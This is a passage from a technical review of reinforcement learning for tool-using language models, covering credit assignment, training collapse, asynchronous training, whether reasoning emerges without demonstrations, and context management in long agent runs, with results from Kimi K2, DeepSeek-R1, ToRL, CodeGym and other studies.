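K2's reinforcement learning also included a loss on a set of hand-picked, high-quality examples, which the report calls the PTX loss. The model kept training on these examples while it learned from its own attempts. This was meant to stop it from forgetting valuable material or overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement learning tasks. It also means this stage involved some imitation and was not purely trial and error.

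Moonshot also lowered the temperature as training progressed. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. A high temperature early on produces varied attempts, some of which may reveal a better strategy, and a lower one later makes the output more consistent. Moonshot found the early variety especially important for creative writing and complex reasoning.

### One score for hundreds of calls

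Suppose a model makes 190 calls to trace a bug to its cause, then breaks an unrelated function while repairing it. The tests fail, and all 190 good calls get the same negative advantage as the bad edit. In a successful attempt, pointless calls get the same credit as useful ones. Some of this noise averages out across many attempts, because calls that help appear more often in successes. But in a longer attempt, more calls share a single score, so the averaging requires more attempts, and each one takes more compute to generate.

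The problem is called credit assignment. In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) address it by scoring each turn separately. They built 422 environments with about 4,438 tools and generated tasks in linked series, usually three to seven per training item, in which later tasks use the results of earlier ones. Each turn has a known set of correct calls, and it earns a reward of 1 if the model makes all of them with the right arguments and 0 otherwise.

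Their turn-aware advantage has two parts. The local part compares the reward for turn t with the rewards that the other attempts earned at the same turn, using the same formula as GRPO. The future part starts from the value

V_t = r_t × (r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + γ²r_{t+3} + …),

where r_t is the reward for turn t and γ, which is 0.5, makes distant turns count for less. Zhou and colleagues compare this value across the group in the same way, halve the result and add it to the local part. If an attempt gets its first two turns right and its third wrong, V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 0. The first two turns can therefore still earn credit although the attempt as a whole failed. If an attempt gets only its first turn wrong, V₁ is 0, because the multiplication by r₁ cancels whatever came later.

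Both parts are necessary. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the local part alone did worse on two benchmarks than when trained with ordinary GRPO, and on one of them it scored slightly lower than before training. Leaving out the multiplication by r_t also made the results worse.

The main limitation is that the method needs known correct calls. A program can generate them for a synthetic task, but most real software bugs have several valid repairs and no official list of steps. Zhou and colleagues prove that, when the group generally does well, a turn that departs from the known calls gets a negative advantage regardless of what follows. They present this as protection against rewarding lucky guesses, but it would also penalise a model for finding a different route that works.

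*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a method that needs only the final score. The paper starts with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with a code tool. The model's accuracy first rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

The cause that the paper proposes is a matter of arithmetic. In the version of GRPO it studies, the average reward counts an attempt once for every turn it contains. Summed over a group, the total push on tool-call tokens is then proportional to

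m̄⁺ − m̄⁻,

where m̄⁺ is the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in successful attempts and m̄⁻ is the same average for failed ones. If failed attempts contain more of these tokens per turn, the total push is against calling tools, even when most attempts succeed.

For example, suppose three attempts succeed in two turns each, with 20 tool-call tokens per turn, and a fourth fails after six turns, with 50 tool-call tokens per turn. The successful attempts and the failed one each have six turns in total, so the advantages are +1 for success and −1 for failure. The successes contribute 6 × 20 = 120 and the failure contributes −(6 × 50) = −300. The sum is −180, even though three of the four attempts succeeded by using the tool.

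Two other effects make this worse. Training averages over tokens, so long attempts carry more weight than short ones, and failed attempts are often long. In 73.6% of training batches, this weighting turned a positive push on tool calls into a negative one. Models also tend to retry after a call fails. If the attempt still ends in failure, the retry gets a negative advantage even when it worked. Training can therefore discourage the retries a model will later need to recover from errors over hundreds of calls.

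The remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, has three components. First, if the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, training adds the same amount to each of them until the average is zero. In the example it would add about 0.43, raising their advantages to +1.43 in the successes and −0.57 in the failure. Second, training compares the average rewards, on the same problem, of attempts that used a tool and attempts that answered directly, and adjusts the model's choice between the two accordingly. Third, it saves tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. Removing any one component lowered average accuracy by about 3 points.

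The table compares both methods with versions of GRPO, using scores in percent. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Method | Model | Test | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-aware | Qwen3-4B | BFCL (multi-turn) | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| Turn-aware | Qwen3-8B | BFCL (multi-turn) | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Turn-aware | Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench | 30.1 | 32.4 |
| Turn-aware | Qwen3-8B | ACEBench | 56.7 | 61.7 |
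| Transition-aware | Qwen2.5-3B | Six mathematics tests | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Transition-aware | Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics tests | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Transition-aware | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 56.8 | 67.2 |

Most gains are between 2 and 5 points, but one score fell slightly. The two methods have no test in common, so the table can't show which is better. The transition-aware method is easier to apply because it doesn't need known correct calls, but it corrects the average push without identifying which calls were good. In the example, a useful call in the failed attempt would still get −0.57. The mathematics attempts had at most six turns, so it is uncertain how much the method would help over hundreds of calls.

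An older approach, used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is to train a second model, called a critic, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. If the prediction rises after a call, the call gets credit. GRPO became popular partly because it avoids the memory and computation that a critic needs, but critics have come back into use for long tasks. The Chinese company Z.ai used GRPO for its earlier GLM models and switched to PPO for GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that the tasks ran so long that the team had to divide attempts into pieces. One attempt at a task might produce two pieces and another nine, which makes group averages awkward. With a critic, the model can learn from each attempt separately.

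### Why training collapses

Reinforcement learning on tool use sometimes works for a while and then suddenly fails. Wang and colleagues gave an early account of this in the RAGEN project in April 2025. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on three small games and a larger one on WebShop, with at most five turns per attempt. On two of the games, the model improved at first and then collapsed.

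Early in training, the model reasoned in varied ways about which option to choose. Later it repeated the same phrases whatever the situation. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training had reinforced wording that happened to earn rewards, so the model's attempts became more alike and gave training fewer differences to learn from. The variation in rewards often fell well before performance did. In one run on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the variation dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not fall until about step 90. Sudden jumps in the size of the updates came later, and the model rarely recovered after them.

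One possible remedy is to train on tasks where the model's attempts still have different outcomes. Wang and colleagues ranked tasks by the standard deviation of their rewards and discarded those with the least variation. On FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it during the experiment. These results are for PPO, and the filter helped less with GRPO.

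Hao, Jin and colleagues found a more specific cause in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (June 2026). They trained two small Qwen models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. After GRPO alone, one model's score fell from 3.5% to 0% and the other's from 12.5% to 1.5%. The scores fell because training made control tokens far too likely. These are special markers that show where a tool call begins or where the model's turn ends. They first appeared in the middle of ordinary sentences. Eventually the model wrote little except a marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by one that ends the turn.

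Hao and colleagues tested one collapsed model on ACEBench in two formats and found that it could still use tools. In the format used in training, it scored 0%, down from 31.6% before training. In a different format, it scored 24.8%, compared with 26.0% before. This is good evidence that training mostly damaged the way the model wrote its calls, and that a score of zero after training can understate what a model is able to do.

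Fine-tuning on correct examples first brought the weaker model up to 17.3% after reinforcement learning, but the other model still collapsed to zero. It didn't help to put correct trajectories directly into the groups of attempts, or to give the model a hint during the attempt and remove it before the update. Both methods train the model on text it would have been unlikely to produce by itself, which Hao and colleagues suspect makes the updates unstable.

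Alternating between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning worked better. When every attempt at a task failed, the model could learn nothing from GRPO, so Hao and colleagues saved the correct solution and later fine-tuned the model on it. The two models reached 20.0% and 23.3%. In another version, a language model also wrote comments on what had gone right and wrong in the attempts, and the two models scored 25.8% and 19.5%.

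However, the remedy hurt performance in the unfamiliar format. On ACEBench in that format, the models that alternated scored 8.8% and 12.0%, compared with 26.0% for the untrained model. They had come to depend on the format they practised. The experiment used only 300 training tasks and models of under 2 billion parameters, so it is better evidence about how collapse happens than about how to prevent it in a model the size of K2.

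Shorter attempts can help early in training too. In AgentGym-RL, another project that Wolfe describes, a fixed limit of 10 turns led to quick progress and then collapse. Training was more stable when the limit grew from 8 turns to 12 and then 15, with 80 updates at each stage. This schedule let the model learn the basics before it had enough turns to explore aimlessly.

These accounts are compatible, since repetitive reasoning, runaway control tokens and an accidental push against tool calls could all occur in the same training run. In each case, training strengthens or weakens a feature of the text that correlates with the reward but didn't cause it.

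### What mattered on longer tasks

Wu and colleagues tested several other choices on TravelPlanner, changing one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 1,198 successful trajectories, which averaged 9.2 tool calls, and then applied reinforcement learning. Model size made the largest difference. With the same reward, the smallest model solved 33.1% of the test tasks and the largest solved 62.8%. The largest had solved 19.7% after fine-tuning alone.

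The best reward depended on the size of the model. The largest model did best with a detailed reward that gave points for each constraint it met. The two smaller models did best when training began with this reward and gradually shifted to rewarding only success. Rewarding only success from the start was never the best option, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough for long tasks. That seems too strong, because it scored only 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best option at every size.

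The most detailed reward produced the best travel planner but made the model worse at other searches. Wu and colleagues gave the models a Wikipedia search tool and tested them on seven sets of general-knowledge questions. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9%. Further training with the detailed reward lowered this to 36.7%, whereas a reward for satisfying whole categories of constraints raised it slightly, to 42.9%.

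More training tasks had a similar effect. With the 3-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 1,000 raised the success rate on travel planning from 37.5% to 49.9%. Another 1,000 tasks added less than a percentage point, while the average on the Wikipedia questions fell from 35.0% to 32.2%.

More elaborate training methods helped only the smallest model. One alternative to GRPO discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, and another starts extra branches where the model seems uncertain. The first raised the smallest model's success rate from 30.1% to 36.9%, and the second raised it to 37.5%. With the largest model, GRPO scored more than 4 points higher than either, and the branching method took about 50% more computing time.

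Finally, Wu and colleagues made some tool calls fail at random during training. The model coped with failure rates of up to 5%, but at 10% it learned more slowly and did clearly worse even when tested with tools that always worked. *ASTRA*'s simulator made 20% of calls fail, but it produced examples for a model to imitate, and a developer can select the examples that show a recovery. In reinforcement learning, frequent tool failures leave the model fewer successes to learn from.

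The study is useful because it varies many choices under the same conditions. But an attempt with nine calls is short compared with K2 Thinking's, and the largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, compared with K2's trillion. Several of the best choices changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so they may well change again in much larger models.

### The cost of slow attempts

In the simplest arrangement, training waits until every attempt in a batch has finished. If seven attempts take five minutes and the eighth takes an hour, the machines stand mostly idle for 55 minutes. This happens constantly with long tasks, because some attempts need many more calls than others and a single call may take minutes. The delay is noticeable even with very few calls. In ToRL, a mathematics project that Wolfe describes, most experiments allowed one code execution per problem. Allowing two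 improved the results moderately but slowed training considerably.

Moonshot trained K2 on machines that alternated between generating attempts and updating the model. To keep the machines from sitting idle, it ran many attempts at once, so that some could generate text while others waited for a tool. It also moved demanding environments onto separate services. *Kimi K2* describes using partial rollouts for the slowest attempts. When a batch has run long enough, the system pauses the unfinished attempts, updates the model with the rest, and resumes the paused ones in the next round. This keeps an attempt that takes an hour from holding up the others. But a slightly different model then continues the paused attempt, so the finished trajectory doesn't show exactly how either model would have behaved alone.

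In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates attempts while another updates the model, and neither waits for the other. Wolfe says most agents are now trained this way. Z.ai adopted it for GLM-5, and according to *GLM-5* (2026), it removed the waiting that had slowed earlier training.

Some attempts come from an outdated model, because the training machines may update the model several times before an hour-long attempt reaches them. The ratio ρ partly corrects for this, since it compares the current model with the one that generated the attempt. But if the two models differ too much, some tokens are already beyond the clipping limits and contribute nothing to the update. Developers therefore have to balance idle machines against outdated data, and longer attempts make both problems worse.

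Memory is another limit. In a language model's attention mechanism, each token can draw on every earlier one, so a straightforward implementation stores a table whose size grows with the square of the text's length. For 20,000 tokens, each part of the model that computes such a table needs 400 million entries. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, this implementation ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, which is shorter than the average travel-planning trajectory. A version that avoids storing the full table needed 25.5 gigabytes at the same length. Such versions are now common, but training on attempts with hundreds of calls still requires far more computation than training on single answers.

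## Whether reasoning appears without reasoning examples

The claim is that a language model will learn to reason in its trajectories if it acts in an environment and receives outcome rewards, even if it was never trained to imitate worked examples of reasoning. Outcome rewards score only the final result, so the model has to find useful steps through its own attempts.

To test this, researchers can look for four behaviours that are reasonable signs of reasoning in a trajectory. In the accounting example, a model might find out which month is wrong before asking why (splitting the problem), run the loop for January alone to see whether it stops a day early (testing a guess with a tool), rerun all the tests after the repair (checking the result), and undo an edit that didn't help (abandoning a failed approach). Wording alone is weak evidence, because a model can write "let me check" and then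 check nothing, and the RAGEN experiments showed that rewards can reinforce stock phrases. To count as evidence, the behaviour has to affect what the model does next and become more common during training.

No experiment tests whether reasoning appears without any reasoning examples, because these models all learn first from web text, which is full of worked solutions. But researchers can skip the fine-tuning that usually follows and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to continue text.

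### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known experiment of this kind involved no tools. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and used GRPO to train a base model with 671 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers before the answer, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

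The model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek called the trained model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, its responses grew steadily longer, although neither reward depended on length, and it began to re-examine its work and try other approaches. In one example, an intermediate version was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait" and started again from the original equation.

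This is strong evidence that a model can learn these habits without being fine-tuned on examples of them. But DeepSeek did tell the model in the prompt to think before answering, and encouraged this with the format reward.

The base model had also already seen plenty of reasoning in its training text. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, that text included a large amount of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek argues that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

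### Adding a tool

Several projects soon tried the same approach with tools. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, gave Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B a search engine for Wikipedia and rewarded it only when its final answer exactly matched the reference answer. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, gave the mathematical version of the same model a Python interpreter, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes a similar method, ZeroTIR, which used the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. All three projects started from base models and gave them no example trajectories to imitate.

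The table compares models trained by reinforcement learning with and without the tool. Scores are in percent.

| Experiment | Tool | Test | Trained without tool | Trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia search | Seven sets of factual questions | 27.6 | 43.1 |
| ToRL | Python | AIME 2024 | about 29 | 43.3 |
| ZeroTIR | Python | Seven sets of mathematics problems | 22.7 | 31.0 |

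The tool helped in every case, but higher scores don't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since Wikipedia contains many of the answers and Python does arithmetic reliably. The trajectories are better evidence of whether reasoning improved.

Search-R1 provides some evidence that the model learned to split questions. Jin and colleagues compared it with a simpler system that searches once, using the original question, and passes the results to a model. Search-R1's advantage averaged about 8 percentage points on three sets of general questions and 16 on four sets that require combining several facts. In those four sets, the model often can't write the second query until it has the answer to the first. The number of searches also rose during training. However, the simpler system had no training on these questions, which probably explains part of both advantages.

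The prompt also contributed to the reasoning. It told the model to reason whenever it received new information and said it could search any number of times. If the model wrote neither a valid search nor an answer, the harness added "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the trajectory. Counting every expression of doubt as the model's own would therefore overestimate how much it reflected.

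ToRL offers clearer examples of checking and repair. In one trajectory, the model's program crashed because it treated a single number as a list. The model read the error message, corrected the program and ran it again. In another, it solved a problem in words, checked the result with code, found a mismatch and corrected its answer. Li and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour and don't say how common it was. The main test also allowed only one code run per answer, so rerunning a repaired program can't explain the score of 43.3%.

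In the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the code ran without errors. The prompt asked for programs, and the model already wrote code often at the start, so training strengthened an existing behavior.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so ToRL's score of 43.3% means 13 correct answers, compared with 8 for the version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to use code. The paper also reports ToRL's average over five tests as 62.1%, but the five scores it lists average 56.1%.

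ZeroTIR allowed up to 20 code runs per problem in its longest setting, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved half of the AIME 2024 problems. But in more than 90% of the correct answers that used code, the model ran it only once. *Agent RL Scaling Law* suggests that the model writes poor code early in training, so attempts with several runs tend to fail and the model settles on a single run. These results are good evidence that a base model can learn when to use a tool, but not that it learns to work through a problem over many calls.

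The benefit of tools also shrank in a larger model. With 32 billion parameters, ZeroTIR averaged between 34.2% and 39.3%, depending on the settings, compared with 35.9% for a model of the same size trained without tools. The larger model may make fewer of the calculation mistakes that code prevents.

*SimpleTIR* (2025) describes an attempt to get a base model to use more turns. The researchers also started from Qwen2.5-7B without examples, and allowed up to 10 turns. To keep training stable, they discarded any trajectory with a "void turn", which contains neither code nor a final answer. They report that the model developed diverse reasoning patterns. For search, *ReSearch* (2025) also describes training without supervised data on reasoning steps. So the basic result doesn't depend on one team or one tool, although four of these projects used small models, most of them from the Qwen2.5 family.

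### What Kimi K2 shows

Kimi K2 is a much larger model and the best-known example of strong tool use without a thinking mode. Moonshot tested it in two ways on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench's software repair tasks. In one, the model wrote a single patch without running any tests. In the other, it used a command line and a file editor and made one attempt. The table gives the percentage scores that *Kimi K2* reports for four models with thinking turned off.

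| Model | Single patch | Working with tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | +14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8 | 54.6 | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6 | 38.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4 | 34.4 | −5.0 |

K2 gained a lot from being able to act, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 gained little and Qwen3 did worse. Claude Opus 4 was still ahead, at 72.5%. K2's lead over DeepSeek-V3-0324 was smaller and less consistent on mathematics competitions, which the models answered in text. On AIME 2025, K2 scored 49.5% and DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 46.7%. On three other competitions, K2 ranged from about 11 points ahead to slightly behind. Much of its advantage therefore seems to lie in using tools rather than in solving problems generally.

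These results show that a model can be a strong agent without a thinking mode, but they don't establish that K2 learned to reason without examples. Its reasoning could have come from at least three other sources.

The first is text that K2 learned to imitate. Its fine-tuning data included tool-use demonstrations and responses from K1.5, which Moonshot had trained to reason at length. Even if those responses were short, they could have taught K2 how to set out a solution. For pre-training, Moonshot also rewrote high-quality mathematical documents in the style of learning notes.

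K2's reinforcement learning also included mathematics and logic problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had developed its reasoning habits through similar training, without using any tools. So even if K2 learned to reason through rewards, the text problems may have contributed more than the software repairs did.

K2 could reason in its visible reply. It scored 69.6% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 8,192 output tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought, scored 79.8%. K2 would be unlikely to come that close without working out its answers.

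Moonshot could separate these explanations by training another K2 without K1.5's responses or the tool-use demonstrations. Its published scores for the base and finished models can't separate them, because the finished model had gone through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Four months after releasing K2, the company added a thinking mode in K2 Thinking, so it evidently thought longer reasoning would help.

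### New abilities or more reliable use of old ones

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 50%. The model may have learned something new, or it may just do more often what it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success is

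1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the base model solves the problem in 2% of attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model would almost certainly do so too. The two models are therefore nearly equal given enough attempts, even though the trained model is far better on a single attempt.

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. They concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning. The trained models usually did better when given one attempt, but when given many, they often did no better than the base models and sometimes did worse. Training had made some correct solutions more likely and others so rare that they no longer appeared.

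*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to a flaw in the standard method, which is that a model learns nothing from problems on which all its attempts fail. Those are also the problems for which it most needs a new approach. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the problems, can take a model beyond the base model's limits.

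*Learning to Use Tools* (August 2026) also reports the same pattern in a model that uses tools. Researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of tool use, then trained it with rewards on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Working tool calls rose from an average of less than one per attempt to about one. Most of the improvement came on problems that the model already solved in some of its 16 attempts, and problems that it never solved remained difficult.

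One weakness of the evidence from pass@k is that a correct answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of being right at least once. Researchers need to read the reasoning behind a rare success before counting it as an ability.

On long tasks, the distinction between old and new abilities blurs, because making existing skills more reliable can amount to gaining a new one. Suppose a software repair takes 20 independent decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the repair about once in a million attempts, so in practice it can't do the repair, even though it can make each decision correctly. If training raised the success rate per decision to 95%, the model would complete the repair 36% of the time.

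Tools complicate the dispute further. Lin and Xu (2025), as reported in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), argue that tools let a model reach solutions that would be extremely improbable in text alone. Part of their argument concerns how many tokens a solution takes. Testing every whole number below a million in text, at ten tokens each, would take ten million tokens, and one mistake could spoil the result. A program of a few lines could do the same work in seconds.

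This is a convincing account of what a model can do with a tool. But a model can also benefit from a Python interpreter without being trained with rewards, so to find out what training adds, researchers have to give the model the same tools before and after training.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, which is separate from Wu and colleagues' similarly titled study of travel planning, comes closer to that comparison. The researchers fine-tuned models to use tools and then applied reinforcement learning. With two improved versions of GRPO, average accuracy and pass@32 on AIME both rose by more than 10 points. A more conservative version, which limited how far the model could move from its starting point, still showed the usual trade-off between accuracy on one attempt and success over many.

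The result suggests that the ceiling depends partly on the training method. But 32 attempts are too few to show that an ability is new. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has only a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Raising its success rate to 10% would increase that chance to 97%, even though the ability was there from the start.

### Why developers still begin with demonstrations

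R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of examples of more readable, conversational reasoning and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning. An early version scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, but it scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%. After the remaining training stages, the finished model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on the instruction test.

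Good demonstrations also give reinforcement learning a better starting point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* compares two ways of making them. The first set came from the ReTool project, which replaced some steps in written solutions with tool calls. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reports that this set had 2,000 mathematics examples. The second set contained complete trajectories from models that had used tools while solving the problem. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 3.7% on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning on the first set and 29.8% after fine-tuning on the second. Reinforcement learning for 450 steps then raised the second score to 68.1%.

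According to the study, the complete trajectories showed the model deciding which parts of a problem suited a tool, checking intermediate results, recovering from errors and reviewing its strategy. The emergence claim is about almost exactly these behaviours. The study is therefore good evidence that examples of reasoning help, but it can't show whether these behaviours would have appeared without them.

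The study also found that models that thought before acting and made fewer tool calls did better than models that called tools frequently or wrote long stretches of reasoning by themselves. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) argues that imitation also tends to limit a model to the patterns of tool use in its examples. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation directly with reinforcement learning.

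CodeGym turns programming problems into tool-use tasks. It breaks a known solution into small functions, offers them as tools and hides some of the data. In one task, the model must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list while looking at only one position at a time. The collection has over 13,000 environments and 80,000 tasks. The tasks take an average of 44 tool calls, which is longer than the training attempts in most of the projects described so far.

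Du and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through general fine-tuning. One copy imitated 10,000 trajectories from programs that solved the tasks, another imitated 10,000 from a stronger thinking model, and the third learned from rewards. The table gives average scores in percent on CodeGym tasks from unseen environments and on six other benchmarks.

| Training | Unseen CodeGym tasks | Other benchmarks |
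|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| Imitating solution programs | 65.6 | 41.3 |
| Imitating a thinking model | 75.0 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 49.6 |

Reinforcement learning did best on both. The researchers take this as a sign that models need to learn actively for their skills to transfer. That overstates the difference, because imitating the thinking model brought 5.6 of the 7.3 points gained on other benchmarks. Imitating the programs brought none, perhaps because a program makes the right calls without explaining why.

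The trajectories showed mixed evidence of reasoning. In ALFWorld, a household text game, one task was to heat a tomato and throw it away. Before training, the model wrote that the fridge was the most likely place to find a tomato and went there. After training, it clearly split the task into finding the tomato, heating it in the microwave and putting it in the bin, and it considered what might go wrong, but its first action was the same. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, often repeated a failed call with the same inputs. It made more calls than the larger models because it couldn't abandon a failed approach.

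Du and colleagues also trained QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that writes long chains of thought. It sometimes worked out the answer in text without using the tools, so they gave it harder versions of the tasks. The next table shows percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles that the models answer in text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
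|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench (retail) | 41.4 → 54.4 | 37.7 → 43.0 |
| τ-Bench (airline) | 26.8 → 31.2 | 37.6 → 43.2 |
| ALFWorld | 66.8 → 80.8 | 62.4 → 64.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 24.2 → 29.0 | 79.9 → 76.6 |

Tool use and reasoning overlap, but training a model in one doesn't fully teach it the other. Practice with tools raised Qwen2.5's score on the logic puzzles by about 5 points, but QwQ had started more than 50 points ahead. If tool practice alone produced general reasoning ability, the gain should have been much larger. Long reasoning didn't guarantee good tool use either. After training, Qwen2.5 beat QwQ on the retail and household tasks, while QwQ did better on the airline tasks.

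This is a good reason to combine them, as *AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did for mathematics. The researchers started with long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, had another model replace difficult calculations with code, then ran the code and inserted its real output. They fine-tuned models on the resulting trajectories before applying reinforcement learning. The reward included a bonus for using code in a correct answer, and the bonus grew with the number of code blocks up to a limit. On hard problems, the models' training attempts averaged about 27 tool calls and 24,000 tokens. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 86.4% on AIME 2025.

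Luo and colleagues describe the ability to correct faulty code as emergent. However, their fine-tuning data included a small number of trajectories in which a model diagnosed a failed program, repaired it and ran it again. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened this behavior, but the model had already been trained on examples of it.

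## How a run is kept going for hundreds of calls or several days

Moonshot AI claims 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls for K2 Thinking. Its tests limited runs to 120 steps on Humanity's Last Exam and 300 on web search, so the top of the claimed range is also the most that Moonshot allowed. The figure is the length that some runs reached under that limit, not a success rate, and the notes on these tests don't break the scores down by number of calls. K2 Thinking scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, but that average includes any questions it answered after a few searches. The model needed 23 calls for a doctoral-level mathematics problem that Moonshot gave as an example. Moonshot also allowed fewer calls in the chat version on its website, so the length of a run depends partly on what the operator permits.

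Running a model for 300 steps is largely a problem of memory. The web-search limits allowed about 7.2 million reasoning tokens in total, but K2 Thinking's context window held only 256,000. A run that used its full allowance at every step would overflow the window during the eleventh. Most steps are probably much shorter, but for all 300 to fit, they would have to average about 850 tokens, including tool results, and a single web page can take several thousand. A long run therefore has to drop some of its history or move it out of the window.

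### What each method keeps and loses

Moonshot used the simplest method. When tool results pushed the input past 256,000 tokens, the harness hid all the earlier tool results and left the rest of the record in place. In the accounting example, the model would lose the yearly code it had read, but keep its own remark that the code counted the last day of each month twice. This needs no extra work from the model, but the model loses every detail it read and didn't write down. It can repeat a search, but that uses another of its 300 steps and may return something different. Hiding results also doesn't help when the model's own reasoning fills the window.

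Another method is to summarise the history, which is known as compaction. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates published mathematics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the context passes a set length, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary that keeps the task, the required form of the output, the results so far, the unfinished work and references to the files the agent will need.

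A summary can preserve the point of a long search in a few lines, but its writer has to guess what will matter later. Losses also accumulate with each summary. The project's longest single run lasted 9.17 days and included hundreds of compactions, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). If each of 200 summaries kept 99% of what mattered in the one before, about 13% would be left at the end.

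For this reason, long runs usually keep important information in files outside the context. FormaTheoria stores a graph of the proof, whose nodes are statements that the agents have proved, still have to prove or have abandoned. After each compaction, the harness puts the graph back into the context along with the agent's current position in it. The abandoned nodes help stop an agent from repeating a failed approach. Files don't shrink over time as summaries do, but they can go out of date, and an agent that doesn't know a note exists won't open it.

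If the notes are good, the harness can also discard all the old context and start a fresh session that reads them. This removes wrong assumptions and dead ends, but also any useful ideas that nobody recorded. Nie and colleagues use this approach to check translations of mathematics into Lean. The reviewing agent receives the original mathematics and the proposed Lean version, but not the translator's reasoning or any earlier reviews, so it can't pick up the translator's misunderstanding from them, although it might make the same mistake independently.

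An agent can hand parts of the job to subagents, each with its own context window. If ten subagents each read 200,000 tokens and return a 1,000-token report, the main agent can draw on 2 million tokens of reading while using only 10,000 tokens of its own context. But it can't directly detect what the reports left out, and two subagents may duplicate each other's work.

### What the harness does and what the model does

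A developer can add all of these methods to a harness without retraining the model. Hiding old results takes only a fixed rule. The other methods also depend on how well the model writes summaries, chooses which facts to record and divides the work, all of which training can improve. FormaTheoria gets its summaries either by prompting the model or by using the model provider's compaction mechanism, so the boundary between model and harness isn't always clear.

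Nie and colleagues found that running independent proofs in parallel instead of one after another cut the elapsed time by 76.1%. Sharing context between tasks from the same section of a source cut the time by 26.5% and the number of tokens by 18.0%, which suggests that separate agents spend a good part of their effort reading the same material. Neither result shows whether summarising works better than hiding.

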